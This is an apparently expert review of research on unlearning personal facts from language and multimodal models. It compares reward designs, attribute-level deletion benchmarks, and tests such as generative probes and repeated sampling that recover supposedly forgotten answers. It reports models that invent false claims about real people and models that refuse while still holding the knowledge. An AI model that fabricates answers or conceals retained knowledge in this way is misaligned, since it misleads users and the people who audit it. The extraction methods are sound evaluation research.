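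*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Zaradoukas, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, replaces the yes-or-no reward with a graded one. In one version, an answer with m forbidden mentions earns e^(−2m), so one mention earns 0.14 and two earn 0.02. Another version penalises mentions more heavily the more closely they relate to the person, so naming "Stephen King" lowers the reward more than naming a minor character. With this second version, the model forgot as much in 500 training steps as it did in 1,500 with the yes-or-no reward. Its final scores were only about 0.02 better, which is small next to the variation between people. Both graded rewards still penalise only listed items, so they would miss "Paper Rosie" as well.

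### One question under three rewards

Both teams use the question "What is the title of Stephen King's first published novel?" The table applies the three rewards to six possible answers. DareU's reward falls as a classifier traces an answer more confidently to the owner who asked for deletion. For DareU, I assume that one owner supplied a biography of King and another a biography of Ernest Hemingway. For PURGE, I assume that the list includes King's name and *Carrie*.

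| Answer | RULE (0 to 1) | PURGE (0 or 1) | DareU (−1 to 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stephen King's first novel was *Carrie*" | 0.5 | 0 | about −1 |
| "I'm not sure, but Stephen King's first novel was *Carrie*" | 1 | 0 | about −1 |
| "I'm not familiar with Stephen King" | 1 | 0 | unpredictable |
| "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | unpredictable |
| "*The Sun Also Rises*" | 0 | 1 | about 0 |
| "The one about a bullied girl who moves things with her mind" | 0 | 1 | depends on the classifier |

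RULE is meant to produce the answer "I'm not familiar with Stephen King", but PURGE gives that answer no reward because it contains his name. The PURGE model actually answered *The Sun Also Rises*, a novel by Hemingway. RULE gives this no reward because it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from right ones. The last answer reveals which book it is without using a listed word, so it passes PURGE's check. Only DareU might catch it, and only if the classifier recognises the plot.

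A model never trained on anything about King would probably guess a title. PURGE and DareU would not change that behaviour, while RULE would train the model not to guess.

### Refusing or inventing

Lu, Pan and colleagues object that refusals reveal who asked for deletion. This objection applies especially to RULE, because its second stage trains the model to answer a question about Rowling and refuse the same question about King. An outsider with a list of names could ask about each one and note the refusals. Zhang, Jin and colleagues worry about the same kind of exposure but think a fluent refusal is safer than gibberish or fabrication, which they argue signal that unlearning has taken place and help attackers work out what was removed.

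If a model admits ignorance about every unfamiliar name, its refusal to discuss a private person wouldn't reveal that the person had asked to be removed. A refusal to discuss a celebrity would still stand out unless the developer made the model refuse questions about other celebrities too. The version of RULE that scored 23.6 on neighbouring facts gives an idea of how much that would reduce the model's ability to answer those questions.

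Inventing answers does not guarantee secrecy either. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* (2025) trained classifiers to tell unlearned models from ordinary ones. The classifiers could detect one unlearning method from the text of the answers alone, even when the questions were unrelated to the forgotten topic. They detected another method, RMU, much better from the model's internal activations, which an outsider usually can't see. Detecting that a developer has altered a model is easier than finding out whose data is gone, but a string of wrong answers about one well-known person would be a strong hint.

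PURGE's results support the opposite objection, raised by Gu and colleagues, that invented answers mislead users. The model trained with PURGE calls Cindy Crawford an actress instead of a fashion model and names the wrong university. A retrained model also guesses, which is a fair defense for a method that aims to imitate retraining. That defense is less convincing for PURGE, which gives the same reward for a false statement about a living person as for "I don't know", so training doesn't favor the honest answer.

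Refusals can also be dishonest. Gu and colleagues found that models trained with one method to say they don't know refused many questions but still picked the right answers in multiple-choice tests on the same material. The researchers therefore ask each question a second time and multiply the share of questions refused at first by the share of those refused again. A model that refuses 80 per cent of questions but answers three quarters of those when asked again would score only 20 per cent. RULE's results on RWKU don't include a test of this kind.

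For facts about real people, refusal still seems the better choice. An invented answer hides the deletion only from users who don't know the truth, and it deceives them. Inventing an answer is easier to justify when the deletion request itself is sensitive, for example if someone wants their link to a court case forgotten and the model's refusal to answer would confirm that there was something to hide.

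Balbastre and colleagues tried a reward for broader answers, which avoids the choice. Their seven-billion-parameter models then gave such answers to about 98 per cent of the test questions and revealed specific facts in about 2 per cent. When asked during training which martial art Bruce Lee created, one model wrote about martial arts and action films in general, with some doubtful film history, and earned the full reward. This approach suits open-ended questions, but a question about somebody's date of birth has no broader answer worth giving.

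## AMU-Bench and CLRP: deleting one attribute of a person and keeping the rest

Someone who wants a chatbot to stop giving out their date of birth may still want it to give their profession. DareU, RULE and PURGE don't offer that choice, at least as their developers tested them. DareU removes what one owner supplied, and the other two suppress everything about a person. Yet people do make requests about single facts. The privacy campaigner Max Schrems asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving a wrong date of birth for him, and OpenAI replied that this was impossible, according to Fortune's *meta archnemesis turns his attention to openai hallucinations* (2024). ChatGPT may have guessed that date, in which case there was nothing to delete. But if a model has memorised the correct date, the developer has to remove it without removing everything else about the person.

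### The task

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fine-Grained Forgetting*, define this task for multimodal language models, which take images as well as text. They treat a person's profile as an image together with a list of named attributes and their values:

p = ( image, {(a₁, v₁), (a₂, v₂), …} )

A deletion request lists one or more pairs of a profile and an attribute, such as a woman and her birthplace, but never all of a person's attributes. After unlearning, the model must not disclose the listed attributes, even if someone rewords the question, but it must still give the others. A developer therefore can't satisfy the request by blocking one prompt or by making the model refuse to discuss the person.

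The developer's optimisation problem is to minimise the model's score on questions about the deleted attributes, while its scores on the person's other attributes, on other invented people and on real people may each fall by no more than a set tolerance. The definition does not refer to a retrained model. It concerns only whether the model discloses a fact, so a model that still encodes the fact but always withholds it would pass.

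Deleting one attribute is harder than forgetting a whole person. In TOFU, the forget set and the retain set cover different invented authors. Here, "Where was this person born?" and "Where does this person work?" come with the same photograph and differ by only a few words. The model's hidden states for the two questions are probably close together, and the same parts of the network probably help answer both. An intervention strong enough to remove the birthplace may also remove the employer, while a weaker one may leave the birthplace in place.

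### What AMU-Bench contains

Lin and colleagues built the Attribute-level Multimodal Unlearning Benchmark (AMU-Bench) from the fictitious profiles in an older benchmark, MLLMU-Bench. For each pair of profile and attribute, a GPT model wrote a cloze question (a sentence to complete), a multiple-choice question and an open question about the same fact. The researchers fine-tune a model on the profiles and then try to make it forget one attribute for 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the people.

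The attributes come in three types. Long-text attributes are descriptions, such as favourite foods or the parents' background. Numeric attributes are dates of birth, heights and salaries. Short-text attributes include birthplace, gender, employer, school, residence and medical condition. The benchmark lists 26 attribute labels, but 12 are variants of "parents", and there are closer to 11 distinct kinds of fact.

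Five sets of questions test the model on the deleted attributes, the same attributes with the questions reworded, the same people's other attributes, other fictitious people, and real people. The forget sets are small. At the 5 per cent ratio, scores change in steps of four points, which implies 25 questions for each attribute type.

### Which facts go first, and what goes with them

Lin and colleagues compared the new method with four training methods: gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation and a form of preference optimization. Averaged over these four methods and three models, cloze accuracy on the deleted facts was 0.33 per cent for numeric attributes, 15 per cent for short text and 20 per cent for long text. They conclude that numbers are easier to forget than text.

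The multiple-choice results complicate this. After unlearning, the open model LLaVA-1.5-13B almost never wrote a deleted number, but it picked the right one from a list 68 to 76 per cent of the time. For long-text attributes, it picked the right answer only 16 to 24 per cent of the time. Exact dates and salaries are hard to write out, so a small disturbance may be enough to stop the model from writing them correctly while it can still recognise them.

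The tables also omit scores for the models before unlearning, so readers cannot tell from them how much a model originally knew. Preference optimization, as implemented here, relies on a reference model trained only on the data to be kept. The tables omit that model's scores too, though it would have been a natural point of comparison.

The next table shows the long-text results for LLaVA-1.5-7B at the 5 per cent ratio. CLRP is the method Lin and colleagues propose. Lower is better for deleted facts, and higher is better for other facts about the same people.

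| Method | Deleted facts, cloze (%) | Deleted facts, ROUGE-L | Other facts, cloze (%) | Other facts, ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 36.00 | 0.460 | 43.96 | 0.366 |
| Gradient difference | 20.00 | 0.374 | 23.49 | 0.265 |
| KL minimisation | 40.00 | 0.444 | 42.28 | 0.348 |
| Preference optimization | 24.00 | 0.272 | 38.26 | 0.195 |
| CLRP | 4.00 | 0.421 | 41.28 | 0.373 |

Among the four competing methods, those that kept more of the person's other facts also kept more of the facts they were meant to delete. Gradient ascent had a mild effect here, but it severely damaged a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. When it was used to remove short-text attributes from that model, ROUGE-L recall of those attributes fell to 0.007, and recall of the same people's other attributes was only 0.159, compared with 0.481 after gradient difference.

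Lin and colleagues claim that preserving the rest of a person's profile is harder than preserving other people's profiles. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, cloze accuracy was lower for the same people's other attributes than for other people's attributes in 12 of 15 comparisons. On the other two models, it was higher in all 30 comparisons. Without scores from before unlearning, a gap in either direction may mean only that one set of questions was harder. The claim is plausible, but this experiment supports it only weakly.

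### How CLRP works

Causal Localization and Retain-Aware Projection (CLRP) suppresses an unwanted attribute without any training. It picks one layer of the model, finds the directions in that layer's hidden states that carry the attribute, and dampens them while the model is running.

**Choosing a layer.** CLRP uses activation patching, which means copying an internal value from one run of a model into another run to find out what that value does. Take the question about a woman's birthplace, Copenhagen, and a second question about her employer. In the first run the model gives "Copenhagen" a high score as the next word, and in the second a low one. CLRP copies the output of a single attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) from the first run into the second, and measures how far the score for "Copenhagen" rises:

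Δ = (score in the patched employer run) − (score in the plain employer run)

It averages Δ over at most eight pairs of questions for each head in ten layers from 12 to 30. It then selects the layer that contains the head with the largest average, and does not use the head itself after that.

This is a reasonable way to find a layer that matters for the answer, but that layer may not be the best one to change. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) cites earlier work in which tracing scores for individual facts did not predict which layer gave the most successful edit.

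CLRP collects features at the chosen layer by recording the difference between the hidden state in a run that involves the target attribute and the hidden state in a matched reference run. For a cloze question, the two runs might be the sentence with its blank filled in and with it left empty. CLRP collects comparable data for the person's other attributes and for up to 200 questions about other people. It also records the model's response to the neutral prompt "Describe the person in the image", which captures what all questions about a person share. It then removes the shared directions from the target features.

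**Finding directions to dampen.** The obvious choice would be the directions along which the target features vary most, but a direction can vary a lot for the target attribute and just as much for the others. CLRP ranks directions by target variation relative to retained variation. Suppose the target features have a variance of 4 along one direction and 2 along another, while the retained features have variances of 4 and 0.1. The ratios are 1 and 20, so CLRP picks the second direction, although the target varies less along it. In matrix form, with S_f and S_r for the variation of the target and retained features, it takes the 20 leading eigenvectors of

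S_r^(−1/2) S_f S_r^(−1/2)

maps them back to the original space, and makes them orthonormal. The result is a matrix V whose columns are the 20 directions.

An ablation supports this step. Replacing the ranking with plain target variation lowered ROUGE-L recall on the deleted facts from CLRP's 0.353 to 0.177, but it also lowered recall of the same people's other facts from 0.372 to 0.299. With 40 directions instead of 20, the combined scores on deleted and retained facts both dropped to about 0.02 or less, which means the model stopped answering usefully.

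**Applying the projection.** The developer attaches a hook, a piece of code that intercepts the layer's output h while the model runs and replaces it with hP, where

P = (1 + ε) I − V Vᵀ

and ε is 0.01. Along the 20 chosen directions this leaves 1 per cent of the original value. Everything else grows by 1 per cent, and the later layers carry on from the altered state.

For open questions, the hook makes a larger change. It computes h + s(hP − h), where s is 2 if more than a tenth of the hidden state's length lies along the chosen directions and 1.35 otherwise. When s is 2, a component along one of those directions is multiplied by 1 + 2(0.01 − 1) = −0.98, so the hook flips its sign and leaves its size almost unchanged instead of removing it. This may well disrupt the later layers, which is the aim, but a probe trained on the altered hidden states could in principle read the attribute as easily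 as before.

### What the CLRP scores measure

In the abstract, Lin and colleagues report that CLRP reduced cloze accuracy on the deleted facts from 20.00 to 4.00 per cent and raised it on the person's other facts from 14.77 to 17.79 per cent. The first figure in each pair is the best rival method's score, not the model's score before unlearning. The deleted-fact scores come from LLaVA-1.5-7B and the retained-fact scores from Qwen2.5-VL-3B. With 25 questions, 20 per cent is five correct answers and 4 per cent is one.

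The cloze scores have a more serious problem, which appears in the appendix. On cloze questions, CLRP suppresses the deleted facts by subtracting 4.0 from the scores of the words in the correct answer, which makes each of them about 55 times less likely relative to the other words. The code does this only for questions about deleted facts, so it has to be told in advance which questions those are and what the correct answers are. An operator using this method would have to keep a list of the facts that people had asked it to delete.

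The retention scores are consistent with this. Under CLRP, each model's score on cloze questions about real people was the same for every attribute type at every forget ratio. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 8.17 per cent in all nine cases, LLaVA-1.5-13B scored 1.31 and Qwen scored 20.26. Nine different projections are unlikely to produce identical scores if they affect the answers, so CLRP probably leaves answers to the retained cloze questions unchanged. If so, the gain from 14.77 to 17.79 comes from comparing an essentially unchanged model with one that training had damaged.

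CLRP is much less impressive on open questions, which test the projection itself. Its ROUGE-L recall on deleted short-text facts was 0.462, 0.566 and 0.562 on the three models, while recall of the same people's other facts was lower, at 0.345, 0.439 and 0.452. The comparison is rough because the questions differ and some of the overlap may come from stock phrases such as "was born in". Still, if a method had removed someone's birthplace, its answers should not overlap this much with the correct ones. CLRP did better on numeric facts for two of the models, with recall of 0.177 and 0.260, although gradient difference did better still.

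The tuning also favours CLRP in this comparison. Lin and colleagues tried nine settings of the projection and ranked them by their scores on the forget and retain questions, which they also used for the main results. They ran the competing methods with a single learning rate for one pass through the data.

CLRP leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it blocks access to the attribute without deleting it. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without the hook. A company that serves the model only through its own website could keep the hook in place, but nobody has tested how reliable the block is. Lin and colleagues did not try adaptive attacks, long conversations or further training, and they acknowledge that a low cloze score may reflect suppression rather than erasure.

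### Deleting selected facts about real people

*PPU-Bench* (Guang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), which does include scores from before unlearning, provides evidence that changing the weights can give better selectivity. It covers 500 public figures whom multimodal models had already learned about in pretraining. To imitate personal requests, the researchers had three language models list, in the first person, the facts each figure would want removed, and took a majority vote.

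Gradient difference failed this test. On Qwen3-VL-8B, its ROUGE-L recall on image questions about the unwanted facts went up slightly, from 0.625 to 0.682. Guang and colleagues then added a loss that compares each unwanted fact f with each fact r to be kept about the same person:

loss = max( 0, 1.5 − (ℓ(f) − ℓ(r)) )

Here ℓ is the average loss per word. The penalty disappears only once the words of f are, on average, about 4.5 times less probable than those of r. With this addition, recall on the unwanted facts fell to 0.207, while recall on the facts to be kept stayed at 0.742. On text-only questions, recall fell from 0.688 to 0.218 for the unwanted facts and from 0.776 to 0.752 for the others. Adding the same loss to a stronger method, MMUnlearner, made the model lose more of the facts it was meant to keep.

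The text-only questions are there because a model may stop recognising a face without losing any facts. Guang and colleagues saw this when they used gradient difference to unlearn whole people. Recall on image questions fell from 0.707 to 0.149, but recall on text questions about the same people rose slightly, from 0.748 to 0.760. AMU-Bench would detect part of this problem, since a model that no longer recognised the face would also fail image questions about the person's other attributes.

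A model may still be able to work out a deleted fact from the ones it keeps. *GONE* (2026) tests for this with indirect questions. If a model has to forget that Einstein won a Nobel Prize, the test also includes a question about which physicist who developed relativity won one. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) looks for the smallest set of supporting facts whose removal would break every such chain of inference. Removing those facts conflicts with the rule that a person's other attributes must survive. The formal definition of unlearning, however, permits such inferences.

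Records and photographs can also lead a model back to a person. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, fine-tuned models on 60 synthetic people and then tried to remove five of them. One method cut Qwen3-VL-4B's recall of those people's attributes from 98.57 to 44.76 per cent. The model still correctly answered 75.56 per cent of the questions that combined clues about the person and their relations, compared with 71.11 per cent before unlearning and 24.44 per cent for a model that had never seen the profiles. Someone who wants only one attribute deleted can remain recognisable. But a question about a colleague could reveal a deleted employer, and AMU-Bench does not include such questions.

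### Locating a fact in text-only models

A developer who knew which weights link a person to a given attribute could change those and leave the rest. Agrawal and Huang (2025), in *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, looked for these weights in the one- and seven-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, an open text-only model. The competition's organisers had fine-tuned both on invented personal details, with questions such as "What is Federica Azure's Social Security Number?"

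Agrawal and Huang used causal tracing, a method related to CLRP's patching. They added random noise to the person's name, which made the model give a wrong number, then restored the original hidden states at one position and one layer at a time to see whether the right answer came back. Restoring layers 0 to 5 worked best. CLRP could not have chosen these layers because its search begins at layer 12. The two results need not conflict, because CLRP patches only the last position in the question, where the model is about to answer, and early layers may retrieve facts about a name that later layers carry to that position.

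Based on this result, they trained only layers 0 to 5 to raise the loss on the forget set and keep it low on the retain set. In the seven-billion-parameter model, the knowledge score fell to 0.147 on the forget set and stayed at 0.946 on the retain set. Training all the layers brought the forget score to 0 but lowered the retain score to 0.341. The final entries did worse on general knowledge, however. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing would score 0.25, the larger model's score dropped from 0.509 to 0.275 and the smaller one's from 0.27 to 0.24. The forget and retain sets also covered different subjects, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether training layers 0 to 5 can remove one person's phone number and keep the same person's email address.

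Tracing may also point to the wrong weights. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) trained OLMo models on invented people's birth cities, phone numbers, email addresses and licence numbers, and let this training change only weights chosen in advance, so the correct locations were known. Existing unlearning methods suppressed the answers but were very imprecise about which weights they changed. A simple gradient method given the correct locations erased the facts much more thoroughly. Precise deletion therefore seems possible, at least when the location of the facts is known, but nobody has that information for an ordinary model.

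### The attribute rate

A different way to judge deletion is to ask what a person's name still calls up inside the model. Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, use a measure called the attribute rate, which comes from earlier research on how models recall facts. They give the model a name, such as "Stephen King", take the hidden state at the name's last token, and convert it into scores for every word in the vocabulary. They then count how many of the 50 top-scoring words also occur in passages about the person, leaving out common function words and word fragments:

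attribute rate = (number of the top 50 words that occur in the passages) / 50

If 15 of the 50 words were like "horror", "Maine" and "novelist", the rate would be 0.30. "Attribute" has a looser meaning here than in AMU-Bench, because any associated word counts, even if it doesn't state a fact about the person.

Yamashita and colleagues ran gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B for each of 20 famous people, stopping when the model gave no correct answers about the person or after 200 passes. The models no longer gave the answers, but the attribute rate hardly changed at any layer, so the name still evoked much the same words as before.

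The paper's own method changes how the model responds to the target's name. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to re-express a hidden state as a small number of active features from a large dictionary. Some features are active mostly for names familiar to the model, and others mostly for unfamiliar names. The method trains the model to switch off the first group and switch on the second in response to the target's name. The attribute rate then fell substantially, especially in the middle and later layers. In the main test, where training stopped before the model lost much other knowledge, the share of correct answers about the forgotten people fell from 81.1 to 46.8 per cent. The best of three versions of gradient ascent lowered it only to 65.5 per cent.

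The lower attribute rate is encouraging but not independent evidence of erasure. The method trains on the hidden state at the last token of the name, and the attribute rate is measured at that same position, so the rate could drop while the facts survive elsewhere in the network. Nearly half of the correct answers remained, which suggests that many of the facts did survive.

The method also makes a model forget whole people, and making a name look unfamiliar would be the wrong way to delete a birth date while keeping a profession. The attribute rate could still help if researchers computed it separately for words tied to the deleted attribute and words tied to the others. It would work better for a birthplace than for a birth date, which a model splits into short strings of digits that could refer to anything.

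## Reading forgotten answers from hidden states

The attribute rate counts the words that a name calls up at one point inside a model. A blunter test is to attach a new output layer to the hidden states, train it on some of the forgotten questions and see whether it can answer the rest. Hadi Reisizadeh, Jiajun Ruan, Sijia Liu and Mingyi Hong ran this test in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, posted in September 2026. The new output layer could often give answers that the unlearned model no longer gave. The paper also proves a theorem about how an answer can stay inside a model without appearing in its output.

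### A direction that the output ignores

At each step, a language model turns the text so far into a final hidden state, R. Its last layer, the decoder, multiplies R by a matrix W and adds a constant to each result, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The next-token probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so adding 5 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

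Now take a direction v in the space of hidden states, and suppose that moving R along v raises every score by the same amount. Whatever the network stores along v then has no effect on the output. The four researchers call v ε-insensitive if the scores move almost in step, meaning that for some number λ

|(Wv)ᵢ − λ| ≤ ε for every token i

With ε = 0, the decoder ignores v completely.

A toy model with a vocabulary of two words, "2004" and "2005", shows the effect. Let its hidden state consist of two numbers, a and b, and let the decoder give "2004" the score a + b and "2005" the score b. Suppose that after unlearning a is always 2, while b is still +1 when the true answer is 2005 and −1 when it is 2004. The scores for "2004" and "2005" are then 3 and 1 if the true answer is 2005, and 1 and −1 if it is 2004. The difference is 2 in both cases, so the model answers "2004" with a probability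 of 88 per cent whatever the truth is. But the right year can always be read from b, for example by a new decoder that gives "2005" the score b and "2004" the score −b.

The general result uses mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let S be the fact to be forgotten, C the text so far and Z the token that the model produces. Let μ_S be the average position of the hidden state along v for each value of S, and τ² the variance of the random noise around that position. Then

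I(S; R) ≥ ½ ln(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

The entropy power N(μ_S) measures how widely the positions are spread, and equals their variance if they are normally distributed. For normally distributed positions with variance 4, noise of variance 1 and ε = 0.1, the hidden state carries at least 0.80 nats of information about the fact, and the output carries at most 0.04. Fully determining a fact with two equally likely values takes 0.69 nats.

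The lower bound comes from applying a standard inequality about the spread of a sum to the hidden state along v, which is μ_S plus noise. The upper bound comes from comparing two facts whose positions differ by δ. Apart from a common shift, their scores differ by at most εδ, so the KL divergence between their output distributions is at most ½ε²δ². The average of δ² over two independent draws is twice the variance, which gives ε² Var(μ_S). The lower bound depends on the network below the decoder and the upper bound on the decoder, so a developer could reduce the upper bound to zero by changing the decoder, without changing the stored fact.

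The theorem requires normally distributed noise, and requires that this noise and the rest of the hidden state be independent of both the fact and the text. Real networks violate the independence assumption because they compute R deterministically from the text, so any part of R that varies depends on the text. The lower bound is also zero for any fact with a finite number of possible values, which is why the toy example needs a direct calculation. These are faults in the formal statement more than in the idea, since the toy example needs none of the assumptions. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) proves a cleaner related result for classifiers, that an unlearned model can match a retrained one's outputs on every training example and still have different hidden states.

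Both theorems show only that this kind of hiding is possible. A trained decoder may have no such direction. Llama-2-7B's decoder produces 32,000 scores from 4,096 numbers, and all 32,000 would have to change by the same amount. Reisizadeh, Ruan, Liu and Hong did not measure ε for any model, so their evidence about actual unlearning methods comes from the probes.

### A new decoder at every layer

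For each unlearned model, the researchers left the network as it was and trained a new decoder at each layer, starting from a copy of the model's own. They call this a generative probe because it writes answers freely. It trained on 80 per cent of the forget-set questions and their correct answers, for up to 50 passes, and they tested it on the other 20 per cent. They used three benchmarks:

- **TOFU**, with the 400 questions about 20 invented authors and the small model Llama-3.2-1B. A separate language model checked whether each answer implied the correct one.
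- **MUSE-News**, in which Llama-2-7B first learns a collection of BBC news articles and then has to forget some of them. One score measures how closely the model continues an article from its opening. Another measures ROUGE-L recall on 100 questions with short answers, such as a name or a year.
- **WMDP** (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. The researchers turned the biology questions into open ones for the model Zephyr-7B, and a language model graded the answers.

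They tested NPO and its simplified version, SimNPO, on all three benchmarks. They also tested gradient difference on MUSE-News and WMDP, and two variants of NPO, SURE and SAM, on MUSE-News alone. SAM is supposed to make forgetting harder to reverse with further training. They tested RMU on TOFU and WMDP. It pushes hidden states away from their usual values on the forget set and holds them in place on the retain set.

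On TOFU, the probes recovered more than the model's own answers revealed for almost every method. On MUSE-News, NPO, SURE and SAM reduced the score for continuing articles to between 0 and 0.3 out of 100, yet probes at several layers still reproduced a good deal of the text. Probes at the last few layers also answered the short questions better than the models did. The researchers present these results mostly as curves. They describe near-zero recitation for all methods, although gradient difference still scored 22.5 and SimNPO 13.9.

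One MUSE-News question is what year the television presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The answer in the article is 2005. PARS is the researchers' own remedy.

| Method | Model's answer | Probe at layer 28 |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 2004 | 2005 |
| SAM | 2001 | 2005, then gibberish |
| SimNPO | 2000 | 2005 |
| PARS | 2012 | "2 Silicon Valley techies" |

Llama-2-7B's last layer is number 31, so the answer was lost somewhere between layer 28 and the output. The theorem concerns only the decoder, but here the last few layers may have hidden the answer. The example is also weaker than it looks because John and Furnish's civil partnership in December 2005 was world news, and a model that had never trained on the article might well give the same year.

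### Why multiple-choice probes missed this

The most surprising result is that the generative probes recovered considerably more from the RMU model than its multiple-choice score would suggest. On the original four-option WMDP questions, the RMU model got 31.2 per cent right, not far above the 25 per cent it would get by guessing, while the SimNPO model got 41.6 per cent and the NPO model 42.5. RMU's inventors had also attached simple probes to the intermediate layers and found little left there.

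A multiple-choice probe compares a few candidate tokens, typically the letters A to D, at a single position in the text. An unlearning method can defeat it by scrambling the ranking of those letters. A generative probe chooses from the whole vocabulary and reads a new hidden state for each token of the answer, so it can pick up information that doesn't affect that ranking. Open questions aren't always the stricter test, because in the AMU-Bench results a model that could no longer write the right salary still picked it from a list.

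A better-designed multiple-choice test gave results that conflict, at least partly, with those of the generative probes. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, Dingeto (2026) used the hidden state at the last token of each option instead of the option letters. The test uses questions the model answers correctly to find the direction in which the states for right and wrong options differ on average, then picks the option furthest along it. With Gemma-2-9B, it picked the right option 85 per cent of the time before unlearning and 39 per cent after RMU, against 35 per cent for questions the model could never answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the figure fell from 85 per cent to 36 with RMU and 38 with NPO. On Zephyr-7B, the model in the WMDP experiment, the drop was only partial, from 91 per cent to 46 with RMU and 51 with NPO.

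Dingeto's test finds the knowledge largely gone, while the generative probe finds a lot of it still there. Dingeto's test uses a single direction, so it could easily miss information that a method has moved elsewhere, and Dingeto does not rule out that further training could bring the knowledge back. The generative probe could overstate how much remains, because it may be powerful enough to supply some of the answers itself.

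### Could the probes have learned the answers themselves?

The researchers call their probe lightweight, but for Llama-2-7B it is a 32,000 by 4,096 matrix, with about 131 million trainable parameters. For the short MUSE-News questions, the 80 per cent used for training is only 80 questions. A probe that large can easily memorise them, and the held-out 20 per cent is meant to detect this.

The safeguard works poorly on TOFU, where every invented author has 20 questions and the answers overlap. If the split ignored authors, about 16 questions on each author went into training and four into the test. The probe could then learn from one question that an author writes historical fiction and use that to answer another. It would only need to identify the author from the hidden states, and the question includes the author's name.

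Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They gave probes tasks that only the probe itself could learn, because the network's hidden states contained nothing relevant. If a probe does well on such a task, its success on a real one is little evidence that the hidden states contain the answer. The equivalent on TOFU would be to make up a second set of facts about each author, train the probe on 80 per cent of them, and test it on the rest.

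A more direct control would be to train the same probes on a retrained model. They would still score above zero, since some answers are easy to guess and the probes contain some knowledge themselves. If they scored 30 on the unlearned model and 28 on the retrained one, nearly all of the apparent leakage would come from these two sources. If they scored only 10 on the retrained model, the unlearned model would have kept a lot of what it was meant to forget. The experiment has no such control, although its two lead researchers had used retrained models for both TOFU and MUSE-News a year earlier.

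Studies that did include such a control suggest that both effects are real. Yong and colleagues probed image classifiers for a class of pictures that the developers had removed. The probe recognised the class 98.2 per cent of the time from the original network, but also 45.1 per cent of the time from a network that had never trained on it. In language models, Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, trained a probe to tell memorised texts from reworded versions and tested it on texts that it had not seen. They then subtracted the probe's score on pairs in which the model had memorised neither text. The remaining signal was 0.323 on a small pretrained model and 0.188 on the same network with random parameters, so more than half of it did not come from memorisation.

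Their other experiment is the best evidence that a trace of memorisation remains. They taught a small network nine secret sentences, then trained it to imitate a network that had never learned them. Afterwards, the trained network's probability of reciting a secret fell to about 0.00003, and it predicted other text just as well as the network it was imitating. The probe still scored 0.922 on it, against 0.661 for the network that had never learned the secrets. This doesn't show that anyone could recover the sentences.

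Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, found that simple probes could still tell which texts belonged to the forget set after unlearning, on both TOFU and MUSE. They split the information about forget-set membership in the original model's hidden states into a part that unlearning removed and a part that the original and unlearned models share. Attacks that try to reconstruct forgotten data tended to work better when the models shared more of this information, which suggests that the measure is meaningful. On TOFU, though, the comparison texts may differ in kind from the forget set, as they do in ordinary membership tests. Some of the shared information may therefore have nothing to do with training, in which case unlearning should not aim to reduce it to zero.

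Other tests avoid training a probe on the forgotten answers. Song and colleagues use ordinary text to estimate how, on average, a model's later layers would transform a middle-layer state, then read off the words that would result. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) copies a retrained model's hidden states into the original model just before the original would state a forgotten fact, and records how much worse the prediction gets. Copying the unlearned model's states should worsen the prediction as much if the fact is gone, and less if it isn't. *TULIP* (2026) also copies hidden states between models, but argues that a receiving model that already knows the fact may complete it unaided, so it uses one that has never seen the forget set.

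The generative probe results most likely mean that unlearned models keep some of the forgotten content and that the published curves overstate how much. Measuring the size of the overstatement requires the retrained model.

### Asking the same question 64 times

A probe requires access to the model's internals, but an ordinary user can ask the same question repeatedly. Chatbots normally choose each token at random according to its probability, so an answer that is unlikely on any one attempt may eventually appear. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measures this by sampling k answers to each question and scoring the one that reveals the most. With a yes-or-no check, leak@64 is the probability that at least one of 64 answers contains the forgotten fact. With a graded check such as ROUGE-L recall, it is the average score of the most revealing answer.

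To reduce the role of luck, they draw 200 answers and calculate the result for all possible groups of 64. If c of the 200 answers leak the fact, the chance that a group contains at least one of them is

1 − C(200 − c, 64) / C(200, 64)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k items out of n. One leaking answer in 200 gives a leak@64 of 0.32, and two give 0.54. The model can thus give a safe answer 99 times out of 100 and still come out as leaking more often than not.

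The table shows their results on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B. BLUR-NPO is another variant of NPO.

| Model | One answer | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.288 | 0.844 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.786 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.692 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.496 |
| Retrained | 0.169 | 0.565 |

On MUSE-News, leak@64 was 0.94 for the original model, 0.90 for NPO and 0.82 for gradient difference. Reisizadeh and colleagues suggest that a single token often causes the leak, because once the model happens to produce the start of a forgotten answer, it generates the rest with high confidence.

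The retrained model scored 0.565 even though it had never seen the forgotten authors, because it guesses many answers correctly when given 64 attempts. For example, one MUSE-News question asks which number would replace bus route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. The retrained model gave the correct answer, 669, at least once in 64 tries, presumably because it is a natural guess. A high leak@64 therefore doesn't prove that knowledge remains, and only the distance from the retrained model's score means much. By that standard, NPO had moved a little over half of the way from the original model to the retrained one, and BLUR-NPO had gone past the retrained model.

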